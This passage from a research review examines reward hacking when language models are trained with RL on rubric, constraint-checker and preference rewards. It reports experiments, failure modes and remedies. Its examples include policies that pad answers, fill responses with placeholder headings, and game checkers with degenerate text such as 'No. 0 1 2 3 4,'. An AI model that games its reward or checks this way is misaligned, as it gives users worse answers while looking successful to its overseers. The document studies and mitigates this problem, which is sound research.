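In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rewards, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. They used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

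A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria a policy had gained credit for since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training grader | Domain | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
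|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The figures before training use the panel's majority vote, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the last column.

The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. When the policy was trained with the weak grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. The policy trained with the weak grader finished well above its starting point, but it lost about a fifth of its gain while its proxy reward kept rising. The problem also occurred in larger policies, with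 14 and 32 billion parameters. When they were trained with the weak grader in medicine, their share of wrong new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 credits that graders wrongly gave in the four main runs. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the response had implied but not stated. In 29%, it accepted a related point or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim required. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors.

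This stability fits the broad-misalignment account. The weak grader already made these mistakes on the base policy's own responses, and training produced more of them. But the categories are broad, and the model that described each error was told to leave out the subject matter, so the responses could have become much stranger without changing the proportions.

### Why a better grader helped

Both graders gave rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound can't explain why the strong one worked better. The difference came from which responses they ranked higher. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Response A meets six of them, while response B meets five and vaguely mentions three more. A weak grader that credits the vague mentions gives A 0.6 and B 0.8, so training favors the worse response. A strong grader gives B only 0.5, so training favors A. Applying a sigmoid to the weak grader's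 rewards would still leave B ahead, because a sigmoid preserves rankings.

GRPO also removes much of the protection a bound might offer, because it standardizes the rewards in each group. If 15 of 16 responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the higher-scoring response gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A small grading error can therefore influence an update as much as a large one.

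Even an accurate grader can reward the wrong things if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy trained with the strong grader against the base policy. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the base policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

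About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. An incentive to add material applies to almost every response, so it is the kind of systematic error that the broad-misalignment account requires. The team notes that this part of the evidence is correlational. They also trained only one policy per configuration.

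### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in true reward, and reduced the fall without changing the reward's bounds. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. To measure true reward, they used scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA.

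With the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Nearly all of the training grader's errors favored the policy. It credited many criteria that the gold judge rejected, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

The team's remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to the same prompt face the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. The results for the largest model were:

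| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak gold score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak gold score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but reduced the later decline. Fu and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern with the sigmoid reward, which suggests that it is not specific to removing extreme scores.

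Dropout doesn't compress high scores. Before standardization, it multiplies every response's expected advantage by the same factor, so it can only act through the noise it adds. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the variance of that noise is

f(1 − f) · Σ (each criterion's contribution to the advantage)².

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1 under the full rubric, but one gets all of it from a single criterion and the other gets 0.1 from each of ten. With f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A policy that exploits a single criterion therefore gets a less consistent training signal than a policy that improves broadly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

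They also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate responses in a group. In medicine, its gold score averaged 27.0% late in training, below the 28.2% without any remedy. They suggest that the method concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

The behaviors that exploited the reward were often ordinary. Late in training without dropout, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Headings are common in chat responses, though responses made up mostly of headings may be rare under the base policy.

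### Combining criteria into one reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a different source of error, the weighted sum that combines separate criteria into a single reward. It describes medical runs that trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty and a reward that stayed between 0 and 1.

The researchers gave each policy two scores, each on a 100-point scale. Coverage is its HealthBench score on criteria specific to each example, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

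| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that cancel credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

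The weighted sum lets a policy miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy additions. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening responses by 42% recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

Grouping criteria, so that a response gets credit only if it meets all of them, changes how much reward a policy gains by learning to meet one more. Suppose four criteria have equal weight, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. With a weighted sum, learning to meet the fourth adds one criterion's weight to the reward. With grouping, it adds four times that weight, but only when the response also meets the other three, which happens one time in eight, so the expected gain is half as large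 as with the sum. If the policy meets each of the other three 90% of the time, the expected gain is almost three times as large as with the sum. Grouping can also reverse the ranking of two responses, which a sigmoid of the total score can't do.

The most direct evidence about ordinary responses came before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither effect was larger than that of paraphrasing an answer, which changed the reward by about 1 point. The reward therefore already favored padding on answers close to those the base policy writes.

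The decline also started early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The policy had written only about 25,600 responses by then (eight for each of 64 prompts per step), so the decline is unlikely to have started with responses that the base policy writes once in a million attempts.

The effect on appropriateness depends on the task. On smaller test sets, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only a little of the loss. Even with the best reward in the medical experiment, appropriateness stayed far below the untrained model's level, so changing how criteria are combined prevents only part of the loss.

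### Instructions that a program can check

A grader can misapply a rubric, but a simple program can almost perfectly check some instructions, such as "include exactly five numbers". In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards equal to the share of such instructions that a response follows.

The experiment used 95,373 prompts, each with a request and one to five constraints. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained with and without step-by-step reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. All were trained using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Averaged over the five configurations, the share of test prompts whose constraints the policy met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality of its answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

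Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a policy went from failing the check to passing it. It also fell by 1.26 points where the policy passed both before and after training, so meeting new constraints was not the only reason for the decline. In three pairs of public OLMo 3 models, the version with further reinforcement learning also met more constraints but gave worse answers than its predecessor.

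Here the reward measures the wrong thing, even if the checker makes no mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave one of the clearest examples in a separate evaluation of existing models. When asked to include exactly five numbers, it responded with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this response full credit, but three judges gave it an average quality score of 2.00. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

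Some of these results support the outlier account's claim about rare responses. For the smallest model without reasoning, Yoon and colleagues measured how likely its responses were under the base policy, given the request but not the constraints. During training, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, and the average length fell from 485 to 152 tokens. So the trained policy was writing text that the base policy would seldom write in answer to the request alone, even though no reward exceeded 1. The constraints themselves probably explain part of this change, since following unusual instructions makes a response less likely under the request alone.

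The proposed remedy, CALIF, uses this measure of likelihood. It adds 0.1 to the reward of a response that meets at least one constraint and whose likelihood lies between two reference values. These values come from the base policy's responses to the same request, one written with the constraints and one without. A response below this range gets no bonus, and a response above it gets no reward at all. Across the five configurations, 34.6% of prompts passed and quality averaged 4.59, slightly above its level before training.

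Both the lower and upper limits mattered. For the smallest model, removing the lower limit reduced quality from 4.01 to 2.16, so discouraging unlikely responses helped. But rewarding likelihood directly, without an upper limit, produced long, repetitive answers with a quality of 1.91. These answers were very predictable under the base policy, so low likelihood is not a reliable sign of a bad response.

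A stronger KL penalty protected quality only by preventing most of the improvement in the pass rate. At a coefficient of 0.05, quality stayed at its original 3.98, but the share of prompts that passed rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. CALIF raised that share to 28.8% with almost the same quality.

### Preference training with a bounded objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective that also covers standard RLHF. The policy maximizes

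expected Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is the policy's response, y′ is a comparison response, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. As *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, RLHF and DPO correspond to choosing the logit for Ψ. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO therefore aims to maximize a probability, as the sigmoid reward does, and this objective can't exceed 1.

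If people always prefer one response to another, the preference probability is 1 and its logit is infinite, so no finite KL penalty can balance it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO then overfits the preference data and effectively ignores the penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which IPO avoided this overfitting.

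IPO gives the policy a target instead of always rewarding a larger gap. For each pair, let h be the logarithm of how much training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds should rise by a factor of about 148 and no further. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compared IPO with DPO and SLiC. The models were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the base policy. With weak KL constraints, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the training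 data.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other methods, and its policies stayed closer to the base policy at the same β. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization, but the smaller models still overoptimized. This supports the idea that a bounded objective can help, though it doesn't always prevent overoptimization.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited number of responses in the preference data. The loss depends on the relative odds within each pair and barely constrains other responses. Suppose the base policy writes each response in a pair 10% of the time, and β = 0.1. A policy that writes the preferred one 0.148% of the time and the rejected one 0.001% of the time meets IPO's target almost exactly. The remaining 99.85% of its responses could be anything. In a small simulated task with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC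 all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

These sequences might be rare under the base policy, but extreme scores from a reward model aren't the reason training favors them. IPO is also an imperfect test of bounded rewards because the reward implied by its policy, β · log(π/π₀), has no fixed upper limit for responses outside the data.

### What these cases leave open

Defenders of the outlier account can reply that rubrics and checkable constraints are not learned reward models. A reward model trained on preferences can misrank ordinary responses and also give extremely high scores to a few strange ones. Overoptimization of rubrics and checkable constraints therefore shows that a bound is not enough to prevent overoptimization, but it does not show that extreme scores are harmless when they occur.

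The sizes of the declines partly support this reply. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader policy lost about a fifth of its improvement on HealthBench. In Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments, the policy trained on raw rewards ended with a win rate below 1% against its own base policy. Extreme scores could have made an otherwise moderate decline this severe.

The training methods also differ. The rubric and constraint studies used GRPO, and when Fu and colleagues used GRPO with their unbounded reward model, they saw no reward hacking. A fair comparison would use the same training method, prompts and true reward for both bounded and unbounded proxies.
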